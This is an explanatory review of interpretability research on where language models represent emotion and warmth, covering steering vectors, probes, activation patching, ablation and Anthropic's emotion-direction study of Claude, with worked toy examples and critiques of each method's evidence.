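# Locating the features behind empathic and stylistic writing in language models

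## What it means to locate a way of writing inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next word; a program draws one, appends it and runs the network again. The same model can write a condolence note or a parking notice. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside such networks, try to find which internal parts are responsible for such differences in style. They have looked for the parts behind warm, angry and literary prose, and behind the manner of particular authors. This research concerns the text a model produces and does not depend on whether the model can feel anything.

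Suppose a user writes, "My dog died last night. He had been off his food for days and I thought it would pass. What do I have to do now?" A model could give the same advice in two ways. It might answer, "Call your vet. They can arrange a cremation or tell you the rules for burial at home. Until then, keep the body somewhere cool." Or it might answer, "I'm so sorry. Losing him overnight must be awful. When you feel up to it, call your vet. They can arrange a cremation or tell you the rules for burying him at home. Until then, keep him somewhere cool, and be gentle with yourself."

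The weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same too, so the difference must lie in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes this particular text. If both runs start from identical input, even the activations are the same until the first word of the reply is drawn at random. Once one reply begins with "I'm" and the other with "Call", the network is processing different texts. Experimenters rarely leave this to chance. They put an instruction before the user's message and compare the activations under different instructions. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told a model to always reply in a named emotion and in no more than two sentences. Locating warmth therefore means identifying something in the activations, or the part of the network that produced it, and claiming that it made the second reply warm.

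### The parts of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, the list has 1,600 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (28 of them in Llama-3.2-3B, the model on which Wang and colleagues did most of their work). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and every token has its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write one layer as

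h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream halfway through the layer, after the attention step. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final token into probabilities for the next one.

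The attention step consists of several attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head computes a weight for every token up to the current one and uses these weights to add a transformed blend of the tokens' vectors to the current stream. In this way, attention can carry information about "died" to the position where the reply begins. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on one token at a time. Its hidden layer has thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation, which is a single number.

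Heads and neurons are the components where a network's computation happens. A direction is a vector in the space of activations along which some property of the text might vary. For example, a warmer text would shift all 1,600 numbers in an activation together, in a certain proportion. An activation's projection is a single number that measures how far it lies along a direction. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, and researchers usually model it as a direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes heads and neurons as parts of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables a network uses.

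Researchers differ on how strictly they define "feature". Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict a concept and causally affect the output. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) count any subspace of the representation as a feature and require further evidence to establish what it means. An "empathy feature" in this looser sense might have no effect on the text.

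Looking for a single neuron that represents warmth is unlikely to work well, because single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. This is possible because a space of 1,600 dimensions has room for many more than 1,600 directions that are nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to several things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Superposition is nonetheless the main reason for using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

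A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a circuit that completes repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a head in an early layer copies to each token the identity of the token before it. At the second B, a later head finds the token marked as preceded by B, which is C, and raises the probability that C comes next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph "responsible for a given behavior", a definition that assumes what an experiment would have to show. Circuits are also hard to apply to prose because most methods for finding them, as Barez and colleagues point out, explain the choice of one token. The warmth of the second reply about the dog comes from "I'm so sorry", from "him" where the flat reply has "the body", and from the last five words, and the circuit behind "sorry"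 may have nothing to do with "him".

### Style, register, tone and empathy

"Warm" can describe a text's style, register, emotional tone or expressed empathy, and a search for warmth inside a language model can find different things depending on which the experimenter meant. Style is how a text is written rather than what it says, and includes word choice, syntax, rhythm, structure and perspective. Register is the variety of language suited to a situation. A vet's invoice and a vet's sympathy card differ in register even if the same person wrote both. Emotional tone is the emotion a text expresses through the way it is written, whatever its subject. Expressed empathy is language that shows the writer responding to, understanding or asking about another person's feelings.

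A reply's tone, its register and its understanding of the user can easily vary independently. The user whose dog died hinted at guilt ("I thought it would pass"). The reply "Oh, you poor thing! At least it was sudden and he never suffered. Sending you the biggest hug" is very warm but gets the message wrong, since the dog was ill for days. "You are asking yourself whether going sooner would have saved him. Often it would not have" is cold in tone but identifies the one thing the user left unsaid. "May I respectfully suggest that a more attentive owner would have telephoned on the first day" is insulting, although its register is courteous throughout.

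For an experimenter the practical difference is that a rater can judge tone from the reply alone. Judging whether a reply has understood someone takes the message as well. A collection of texts labelled warm and flat may therefore contain no information about understanding, and a direction drawn from it will not acquire any. (EPITOME, a coding scheme for supportive replies, scores emotional reactions separately from interpretations and explorations.)

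Wang and colleagues separated the tone of a text from its content. Their LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's output, was told to decide whether a text's style matched a target emotion based on tone and attitude, regardless of whether the content was good or bad news. In one example, the instruction is to express anger, while the user reports a brainstorming session that went well. They use "style" for what is called emotional tone above, and their judge did not rate whether a reply had understood what the user felt.

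### Finding a direction and adding it

Much of the research rests on two formulas. The difference of means gives a candidate direction:

v = mean(h on warm texts) − mean(h on flat texts)

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, either at one token or averaged over a whole text. Steering then adds a multiple of that direction while the model generates:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards flatness.

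In a simplified network with only two numbers per activation, three warm texts might give (5, 2), (6, 1) and (7, 3), with a mean of (6, 2), and three flat texts (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), with a mean of (2, 2). Subtracting the flat mean from the warm mean gives v = (4, 0). The second number cancels because it varies in the same way in both groups. Steering a flat text at (2, 3) with α = 1 moves it to (6, 3), among the warm texts. Steering it with α = 5 moves it to (22, 3), an activation that no real text produces, so there is no reason to expect good prose.

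*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of arithmetic popular. Earlier methods for steering language models needed a trained classifier or a fresh optimisation for each vector. Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through GPT-2 XL, recorded the activations at one layer, scaled the difference between them and added it to the residual stream near the start of a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

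The showcase examples are weak evidence, because the researchers tried out pairs until some worked and printed the best of three completions. They also ran a systematic test, in which the model had to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment and a classifier scored the result. In a later revision that added Llama 3 8B, steering raised the success rate from 41.7% to 66.9% for turning negative reviews positive, and from 13.8% to 26.8% the other way. Steering towards the positive also made the text less fluent, moving it from 6.1 to 15.2 on a measure where lower is better. The famous completion, in which somebody is now in love, changes what the text says at least as much as how it says it. Sentiment of this kind is related to emotional tone, but an experiment on sentiment cannot replace one on tone.

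When warm texts also tend to be longer, the formula gives a direction that mixes warmth with length. The warm reply about the dog, for example, has 47 words and the flat one has 25. Suppose the second number in the toy network tracks length, and the warm texts are at (5, 5), (6, 4) and (7, 6). Their mean is now (6, 5) and the flat mean is still (2, 2), so v = (4, 3). Steering an average flat text with α = 1 moves it to (6, 5), which makes it longer as well as warmer. Measuring warmth with v can also rank texts wrongly. Scaled to unit length, v is (0.8, 0.6), so a short warm text at (6, 1) scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.4, while a long flat text at (2, 7) scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.8. More texts of the same sort would not fix this, because v would stay near (4, 3).

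The experimenter can fix this by choosing flat texts that are as long as the warm ones. If their mean is (2, 5), the subtraction gives (4, 0) again. Wang and colleagues did something similar for subject matter. For each event, they had six replies, each in a different emotion, and subtracted the average of the six from each reply. This cancels whatever the replies share, but not a trait that accompanies one emotion every time, such as exclamation marks in the replies that express surprise. Joshi and colleagues use sentiment and topic to illustrate the general rule that if two traits always change together in the data, no method can recover either of them separately. Labeling the texts does not prevent this. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), vectors averaged over 80 pairs of correct and wrong answers changed direction with the pool that supplied the pairs, although the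 labels meant the same in both pools.

Small samples add noise on top of the bias. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples of one type of prompt varied so much that the variation hid real differences between types of prompt. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between the size of the gap between the two means and how well steering worked.

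### Three grades of evidence

A part of a language model is responsible for warm writing if it makes the text warm when the model runs without intervention. Experiments on style and tone provide three grades of evidence: that the property can be decoded, that adding the part is sufficient to produce it, and that the part is necessary for it. Each falls short of showing responsibility, for a different reason.

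A property is decodable if a probe, a simple classifier, can read it off the activations. The simplest probe projects h onto v and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control and subtracting its accuracy. If a probe scores 90% on warm against flat writing but 85% on random labels, the 90% is little evidence that warmth is decodable. Even with a low control score, 90% shows only that the information is present. Once the reply has begun with "I'm so sorry", those words are part of the input to every later step, so a probe on the very first layer can detect them even if that layer played no part in producing them. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusal, where a model declines a request. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer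 computes it, since an earlier layer may hold some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal.

Adding the part and getting warm text is better evidence, because it shows that the part can influence the output. Researchers often call this sufficiency, but they use the word for two different tests. In the strict test, defined by Barez and colleagues, the experimenter replaces everything outside the part with reference values and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Steering adds the part but leaves the rest of the network running, so it shows only that the part and the rest of the network are enough together. Wang and colleagues use "sufficient" in this weaker sense.

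A more awkward problem is that an added vector could make replies warm through a path the network never uses when it writes a warm reply unprompted. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) works through an analogous case, in which an intervention reproduces the right output through components that are dormant in the normal run. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the absence of such dormant paths among the assumptions behind experiments that swap activations from one run into another. Researchers can test for these paths, but a successful output does not rule them out.

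Necessity calls for removal, or ablation. To remove a direction w from an activation, one subtracts the projection:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Researchers remove a head or a neuron by setting its output to zero or to its average. Barez and colleagues calculate a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after removal to performance before. If replies average 1.5 on a warmth scale from 0 to 2 before removal and 0.6 after, the necessity score is 1 − 0.6/1.5 = 0.6.

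A high score can mislead because removing a component does damage of its own. In the clean version of the toy example, taking v = (4, 0) out of a warm text at (6, 2) leaves (0, 2), but none of the six texts, warm or flat, had a first number below 1. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that setting components to zero can cause disruptions that never occur in the working model. Substituting the flat average instead would give (2, 2), which is in the range of the flat texts. Some parts are also needed to write anything sensible, so removing them lowers warmth along with everything else. Barez and colleagues therefore add a score for specificity, the share of the total effect that falls on the target. If an ablation lowers warmth by 0.9, fluency by 0.8 and accuracy by 0.1 on comparable scales, its specificity is 0.9/1.8, or one half.

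A low score can also mislead, because networks often hold the same information in several places. A part may produce the behaviour in every ordinary run, yet removing it may change nothing because other parts compensate. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

All these scores depend on what the experimenter measures. When Wang and colleagues removed or boosted neurons and heads, they measured how far the activations lay along the emotion direction, which was also how they had picked the components. A drop in that score shows that the components contribute to the direction. Finding out whether a reader would find the reply less angry requires scoring the text, which they did not do in those tests.

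## How models recognise emotion in the text they read

A model recognises the emotion in a text when its activations, or its answer to a question, identify that emotion. It expresses an emotion when its own writing has that tone. A model that would label the message about the dog "sadness" can still write the flat reply. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, measured both recognition and expression in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. A probe on the model's final-layer activations correctly classified users' messages as neutral or as one of six emotions 79% of the time. Yet without special instructions, the model answered only 18% of angry messages in an angry tone. When instructed "You are very emotional", it replied sadly to 95% of sad messages, but only about one in seven of its sad replies was to a sad message.

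Many claims to have found emotion circuits in language models are only about how models recognise emotion. Wang and colleagues instead studied the tone of the model's own replies. Recognition matters for empathic writing because a model can hardly respond to a feeling it has not recognised. But the part of a model that recognises sadness in a message may have no influence on the tone of the reply.

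### Where a one-word answer forms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, asked ten models with 1 to 14 billion weights to name the emotion in short descriptions of real events. The descriptions came from crowd-enVENT, a collection in which paid volunteers recalled an event that had made them feel a given emotion. Each prompt contained two solved examples (one was "My dog died last week", with the answer "sadness"), then a new event and the word "Answer:". The model's answer was the label, out of 13, to which it gave the highest probability. Models matched the writer's label at least about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% for random guessing. Tak and colleagues then kept only the events that a model had labelled correctly, at least 2,700 for each model. Their findings therefore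 describe how models arrive at the writer's label on easier texts.

They first trained a linear probe on the last token at every layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, accuracy rose until layer 10 and then levelled off. A small non-linear probe did much better in the early layers, so some of the information was already there in a form a linear probe cannot extract.

Activation patching tests whether an activation influences the model's answer. The experimenter runs the model on a source text, saves an activation, and copies it over the corresponding activation while the model processes a target text. For example, the source could be "A housemate came at me with a knife" (fear) and the target "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" (pride), both events from the collection. If the patch works, the model answers "fear" for the target text.

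Tak and colleagues patched the last token in windows of five consecutive layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying the residual stream did nothing in the early layers and worked well from about layer 10, which is unsurprising because by then the stream contains a nearly finished answer. Copying only the attention outputs is more informative, and it worked only around layers 9 to 11. Copying the MLP outputs worked in slightly later layers. Setting the attention outputs of layers 9 to 11 to zero also reduced accuracy the most, whereas removing later attention had little effect. The other nine models showed the same concentration in the middle of the network.

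Tak and colleagues propose that attention in the middle layers gathers emotional information from the description and brings it to the last token, where the MLP blocks process it further. The attention weights fit this account: the last token first attends to emotionally important words at layer 9. As a control, they asked the model for the first word of the description instead of its emotion, and the final layers mattered most. The middle layers are therefore not equally important for every question in the same format. However, finding the first word requires no judgement about the text. A control that asked for the topic of each event would show whether these layers handle emotion in particular or any choice among labels.

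### Changing the evaluation of an event

Appraisal theory in psychology holds that emotions arise from how people evaluate a situation, such as whether it is pleasant, whether somebody else caused it, and whether they could have predicted it. The same event can therefore produce different emotions. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) describes a person who wrote about organising an aunt's funeral. The writer had felt proud, but most readers inferred sadness. Ratings for control were low when the event was read as sad and high when it was read as a source of pride.

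The writers in crowd-enVENT rated their own events on more than twenty such appraisals. The cobbler scored 5 out of 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency, the degree to which someone else was responsible. The knife scored 1 and 5. For each appraisal a, Tak and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict the rating from the activation, which gave them a vector v_a. These vectors overlap, so they removed from each one whatever lay along the others:

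z_a = (I − P_−a) v_a

Here I is the identity matrix, and P_−a projects a vector onto the span of the other appraisal vectors. If the pleasantness vector were (3, 2) and the only other appraisal vector were (0, 1), the remainder would be (3, 0). They then steered the model with z_a, scaled to unit length.

At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, adding pleasantness produced more answers of "joy" and "pride", and subtracting it produced more "sadness", "guilt" and "anger". Adding other-agency increased "anger", while subtracting it increased "guilt". Adding pleasantness and subtracting other-agency together made "pride" more common and "joy" disappear, as the theory predicts for a pleasant event that people bring about themselves. The method failed elsewhere in the network. In early layers, adding pleasantness could reduce "joy" and "pride", and in late layers it had much less effect.

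These results are harder to dismiss than a successful patch because the vectors came from ratings of events, not from emotion labels. Still, the ratings correlate with the labels, and Tak and colleagues accept that appraisals might only accompany emotions in the network without causing them. They also present the method as a way to shape emotional text generation, although they measured only the choice of a single word. They did not test whether adding pleasantness at layer 9 would make a whole reply sound more cheerful.

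### Emotion words and emotional meaning

A network that only detected emotional words would also attend to them. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) asked whether the circuits found in earlier studies respond to emotional meaning or to words such as "devastated". Many texts in crowd-enVENT contain explicit emotion words, so a probe trained on them could succeed by detecting either the meaning or the words. Keeman's claim that all of the earlier studies used such texts is too strong, however, since neither the knife nor the cobbler description names an emotion.

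A passage can convey grief without an emotion word, as in "She took the dog to the vet and came home with the collar. At six she filled the bowl, and then she emptied it." A keyword detector would miss the grief in this passage but flag a library notice that reads, "Our books on grief are now on the second floor, next to the travel guides." A meaning detector would do the reverse. Both would flag "Grief overwhelmed her when the dog died", so sentences like that can't be used to distinguish the two detectors.

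Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that contain no emotion words. One describes a woman's table set for two, with a photograph and an urn opposite her seat. The scenes cover eight emotions, with three topics per emotion and four scenes per topic, and every scene has a neutral counterpart. For comparison, Keeman used 80 texts from crowd-enVENT that contain explicit emotion words. The models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Keeman used the prompt format of Tak and colleagues and trained probes for two tasks, detecting whether a text is emotional and identifying which of the eight emotions it conveys.

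The scores are AUROC values. For detection, AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random emotional text above a random neutral one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For naming, it averages similar comparisons between emotions. Keeman compares the naming scores with a chance level of 12.5%, but that is the chance level for accuracy, not AUROC.

| Model | Layers | Layer where detection levels off | Naming with emotion words | Naming without them |
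|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 16 | 4 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 16 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 32 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 32 | 4 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 42 | 4 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 42 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

The probes detected emotion perfectly or almost perfectly in text without emotion words, in all six models (0.999 or 1.000). Naming the emotion was slightly worse without those words, mostly in the smallest models. To check whether the probes had just learned to separate vivid prose from dull prose, Keeman wrote 24 vivid scenes with no emotional content, about things like watchmaking and tidal flats. The detection probe for the instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B gave these scenes an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes.

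Keeman concludes that models have two separate mechanisms, one that registers emotional significance early and one that assigns a category later, with some help from keywords. A single representation could also produce these scores. If texts about rage and grief lie close together in activation space and both lie far from neutral texts, emotion will be easy to detect but harder to name.

Keeman tried to settle this by patching, which here meant copying activations from texts with emotion words into runs on the keyword-free scenes. When both texts conveyed the same emotion, 75 to 87.5% of patches succeeded, though with only 8 pairs. When the emotions differed, all 17 succeeded. Keeman interprets this to mean that a patch from a rage text conveys only that something emotional is going on, and that the model then correctly identifies the grief in the scene it is reading. But the paper defines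 success as a shift of the answer towards the source emotion. By that definition, a perfect score means that the model identified the grief scene as rage, and the patch would have transferred the category that Keeman says it does not. The case for two mechanisms is weak until someone resolves this contradiction.

The removal experiments are easier to interpret, and they complicate the idea that a few middle layers are decisive. In the instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B, removing the attention output of layer 9, which lies within the range Tak and colleagues had identified, cut naming accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the scenes without them. But without emotion words, 12 of the 16 attention layers each reduced accuracy by more than 20% when removed individually, compared with just one layer when the words were present. In Gemma-2-9B, no single attention layer was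 that important for either kind of text. Larger models probably distribute the processing across several layers that can compensate for one another's removal, which would also explain why Tak and colleagues needed wider patching windows for them.

### Words that merely go with emotions

Removing the names of emotions leaves plenty of other clues. Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, enlarged the collection to 192 pairs of emotional and neutral scenes. In one pair, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund, while in the neutral version the fund has grown. The angry scene has "thrown", "zero" and "withdrawal" where the neutral one has "sorted", "grown" and "automatic". A simple sentiment word list could distinguish the emotional scenes from the neutral ones better than chance, partly through words such as "death" and "died". As Keeman points out, none of the words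 it picked up names an emotion, but a probe can use "died" just as easily as "devastated" to tell the scenes apart.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well such clues identify emotion without a language model processing the text. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words it tends to appear near. Barenholtz averaged these vectors over whole stories, ignoring word order. A language model had written the stories with instructions never to name the character's emotion or use a synonym, the same instruction that Anthropic's researchers used when they derived emotion vectors from Claude. The averages identified the right emotion out of 12 in 41 to 51% of cases, compared with 8.3% for guessing. In a collection of Reddit comments, discarding every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUROC by only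 about 0.01.

Barenholtz did not test Keeman's scenes, and language models may well do more with them than average their words. But Keeman's results now seem too narrow to establish that models compute emotional meaning. They show that models can detect emotion when the text does not name it, but the models could still be relying on learned associations between words, such as "urn" and "funeral".

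The passage about the collar can be turned into a stricter test. The same words can be rearranged to describe an ordinary day: "She took the collar to the vet and came home with the dog. At six she emptied the bowl, and then she filled it." Averaging the word vectors gives the same result for both versions, so a probe that separated many unseen pairs like this would have to rely on how the words combine. Barenholtz likewise expects the best evidence about the models themselves to come from steering and from texts in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly constant.

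### How the signal changes with depth and time

Zhang and Zhong used about 400,000 Reddit-style posts, far more text than Keeman used. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the emotions and had also rewritten or invented roughly two fifths of the posts. They trained small non-linear probes at five depths to predict these labels, so the probes' accuracy measures agreement with Qwen3-32B's labels. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, accuracy was 73.6% at layer 7 of 28, peaked at 77.6% at layer 14 and ended at 76.7%. In Qwen3-4B, it was 63.6% at layer 9 of 36, peaked at 79.8% at layer 27 and ended at 78.8%.

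Emotion becomes readable during the first half or three quarters of the network and stays readable. Zhang and Zhong describe it as strongest in the middle layers, but the decline after the peak is one percentage point, which is closer to a plateau. The plateau does not show which later layers use the information, if any do.

They also report chance accuracy at layer 0, before any processing, and treat this as a measure of how much emotion is present without context. The result can't measure that, because their probes read only the last token, which in their chat format is the same marker for every message. Before the first layer, that token's vector contains nothing about the message. Averaging the vectors of all the words, as Barenholtz did, would have been a fairer baseline.

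To find out how long the emotion of a user's message remains detectable, Zhang and Zhong let the models write replies of up to 512 tokens and trained probes to recover that emotion from the activations at each point in the reply. They tracked the probes' accuracy for 400 tokens. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy, surprise and disgust faded quickly, although the probes often confused disgust with anger. Zhang and Zhong suggest that an assistant acknowledges good news in a sentence and moves on, but keeps up a calming or sympathetic tone with someone who is angry or afraid.

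If they are right, the probe may be detecting emotion from the reply rather than from a lasting trace of the message, since three hundred tokens of reassurance are good evidence that the user was frightened. One could check this by attaching the same neutral reply to messages with different emotions and running the probe again. Any remaining accuracy could not come from the reply's wording, but it might still come from attention to the original message, so the experimenter would also have to block that attention from some point in the reply onwards.

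## Emotion directions and the tone of a model's replies

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions that respond to emotion in a text also influence what a model writes next. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. They derived directions for 171 emotions and found that these respond to the user's situation and partly predict the tone of a reply before its first word. Adding the directions to the model's activations also changes the reply. The researchers call the resulting behaviour "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything.

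Earlier work had found something similar for sentiment, the contrast between positive and negative. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues showed that language models represent sentiment linearly, that this representation influences the output, and that context such as a negation changes it. But a single sentiment direction can't distinguish a tender reply from a cheerful one, because both are positive.

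### From stories to directions

Claude itself wrote the texts for the emotion directions. Each text was a one-paragraph story about a character who felt one of the 171 emotions in one of 100 situations, such as a neighbour's dog repeatedly escaping into the character's yard. The full design has 12 stories for each combination of emotion and situation, or 205,200 in total. In one of the "loving" stories, which could not use that word or its synonyms, a man sets his alarm half an hour early to bring the dog fresh water and a tennis ball.

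Sofroniew and colleagues ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all stories about the same emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions:

v_e = m_e − (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_171) / 171

Here m_e is the mean activation for emotion e. Finally, they tried to remove patterns unrelated to emotion. They generated neutral conversations and found the principal components of the activations, which are the main directions along which the activations vary. They took enough components to cover half the variation and subtracted from each emotion vector its projection onto them. This step mostly reduced token-to-token noise, and the main findings also held without it.

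Suppose each activation in a network has two numbers, and the activations average (6, 5) for loving stories, (0, 5) for angry ones and (0, 2) for sad ones. The mean of these three averages is (2, 4), and subtracting it from the loving average gives an initial loving vector of (4, 1). If neutral conversations vary mainly in the second number, the last step sets that number to zero, which leaves (4, 0).

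Because of the subtraction, the "loving" direction points from the average emotion towards love, not from flat prose towards warm prose. The researchers grouped the 171 emotions by similarity, and 98 fell into the groups they labelled fear, anger and despair. A high "loving" reading may therefore partly reflect an absence of fear, anger or despair in the text. The stories are also about affection for a partner, a child or a dog, which differs from a writer's kindness to a stranger. The researchers also derived directions from conversations, and their readings agreed well with those from the stories for most emotions, but much less for "loving" and "calm".

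### What the directions respond to

In one check, Sofroniew and colleagues used 12 user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one message, the user's dog has died after fourteen years, and the user does not know what to do with all his things. They measured the cosine similarity between each emotion direction and the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was generally high for the emotion each message was meant to suggest. The "loving" direction was active on all 12 messages, including one from a user whose best friend had confessed to inventing her life story.

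These messages still contain words associated with emotions, such as "passed away". Another test, of the kind Barenholtz recommends, changed only the dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user reports having taken for back pain. Anthropic's shorter companion article, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that as the dose became life-threatening, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell.

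In a second version, the user feels great, has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the doses. In later layers, the reading on the "terrified" direction was higher for the larger dose, especially at the colon. Since the user is cheerful either way, this difference reflects the danger of the dose rather than the user's mood. A model needs this distinction to reply well, because matching the user's mood would be dangerous here.

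Similar emotions have similar directions. The first principal component of the emotion directions accounts for 26% of their variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position on this component correlates with valence (pleasantness) at r = 0.81. The second component accounts for 15% of the variation and correlates with arousal (intensity) at r = 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, since they would expect even simple word embeddings to have a similar structure.

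Other researchers have found the valence pattern in models whose weights are public. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude write another 205,200 stories and ran them through Gemma-2-27B, a model not trained as an assistant. The correlation was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, but the arousal result appeared only with all 171 emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations with valence of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, found that the responses to unnamed emotions and to changing numbers also appear in Llama 3.1 8B. Such work matters because Anthropic studied a single closed model and did not release its code, as *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* points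 out.

Hollowell also examined where in a text each direction is most active. When a document contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time, which is evidence against the directions being keyword detectors. But at least 52% of the directions peaked on tokens that express no concept. The passage around such a peak may express the right emotion without showing what the direction responds to.

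### The colon before the reply

A probe that measures emotion in a reply may only be detecting the reply's words. Measuring at the colon just before the reply avoids this problem because the model has not written the reply yet. The colon is also the same in every conversation, so any difference in its activation must come from the preceding text.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the tone one would expect in the reply. One user has just lost a job after fifteen years, another calls the model's last answer useless, and a third has put an entire retirement fund into a cryptocurrency. All the messages end with "What do you think?" The researchers compared the emotion readings at a full stop near the end of each message with those at the colon before the reply. The "loving" reading was substantially higher at the colon in all eight cases.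 They conclude that the model prepares a caring response whatever emotion the user expresses.

They then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. These averages correlated more strongly with readings at the colon (r = 0.87) than with readings on the user's message (r = 0.59). This is the paper's most relevant finding for empathic writing, because it suggests that the tone of a reply is at least partly set before the model writes the first word.

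The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because it comes from only eight messages and no reader judged the replies. The "emotion" of a reply was the average reading of the same probes over its text, starting one token after the colon. Many readers would call the reply to the user who lost the job brisk, since it goes straight from "That's a rough situation, especially after 15 years" to "A few thoughts".

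A single correlation for all the emotions can also be high just because some emotions always have higher readings than others. If "loving" is always high and "angry" always low when the assistant is speaking or about to speak, the readings at the colon will correlate strongly with those in the reply, even if they contain no information about the particular conversation. Pairing the colon readings from each conversation with the reply readings from another would show how much of the 0.87 comes from these constant differences between emotions.

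Readings on the message barely correlate with those at the colon (r = 0.11). If all three published correlations came from the same data, the message and colon readings would together account for about 100% of the variation in the reply readings, which is implausibly high. The correlations may come from different selections of emotions.

The rise in "loving" has a similar problem, because it also occurs for messages that don't call for comfort. Of the eight messages, one is about a boring sales report and another is about 3,000-year-old honey from Egyptian tombs. The rise may therefore reflect an assistant's habitual courtesy. Removing the main components of neutral text would not necessarily have eliminated this, because the instructions for the neutral conversations ruled out pleasantries such as "Great question!" Connecting the rise with empathy would require showing that it is larger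 for the user who lost their job than for the one who wrote about honey.

### One phrase at a time

The emotion directions are mostly local, meaning they track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, "loving" was especially active on the warmer phrases of the reply, such as "I'm sorry". In the warm reply about the dog, readings would probably be high on "I'm so sorry" and "be gentle with yourself", and lower on the sentence about cremation. In Anthropic's example of a story, the readings follow a character's emotions while Claude writes about that character, and may return to the assistant's at the end.

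Earlier context still has an effect. In another test, a user writes that things in a ten-year marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. Once the wording is the same, the two versions differ very little in the early layers. Some of the difference persists in the late layers, where "happy" is substantially higher at the colon in the good version.

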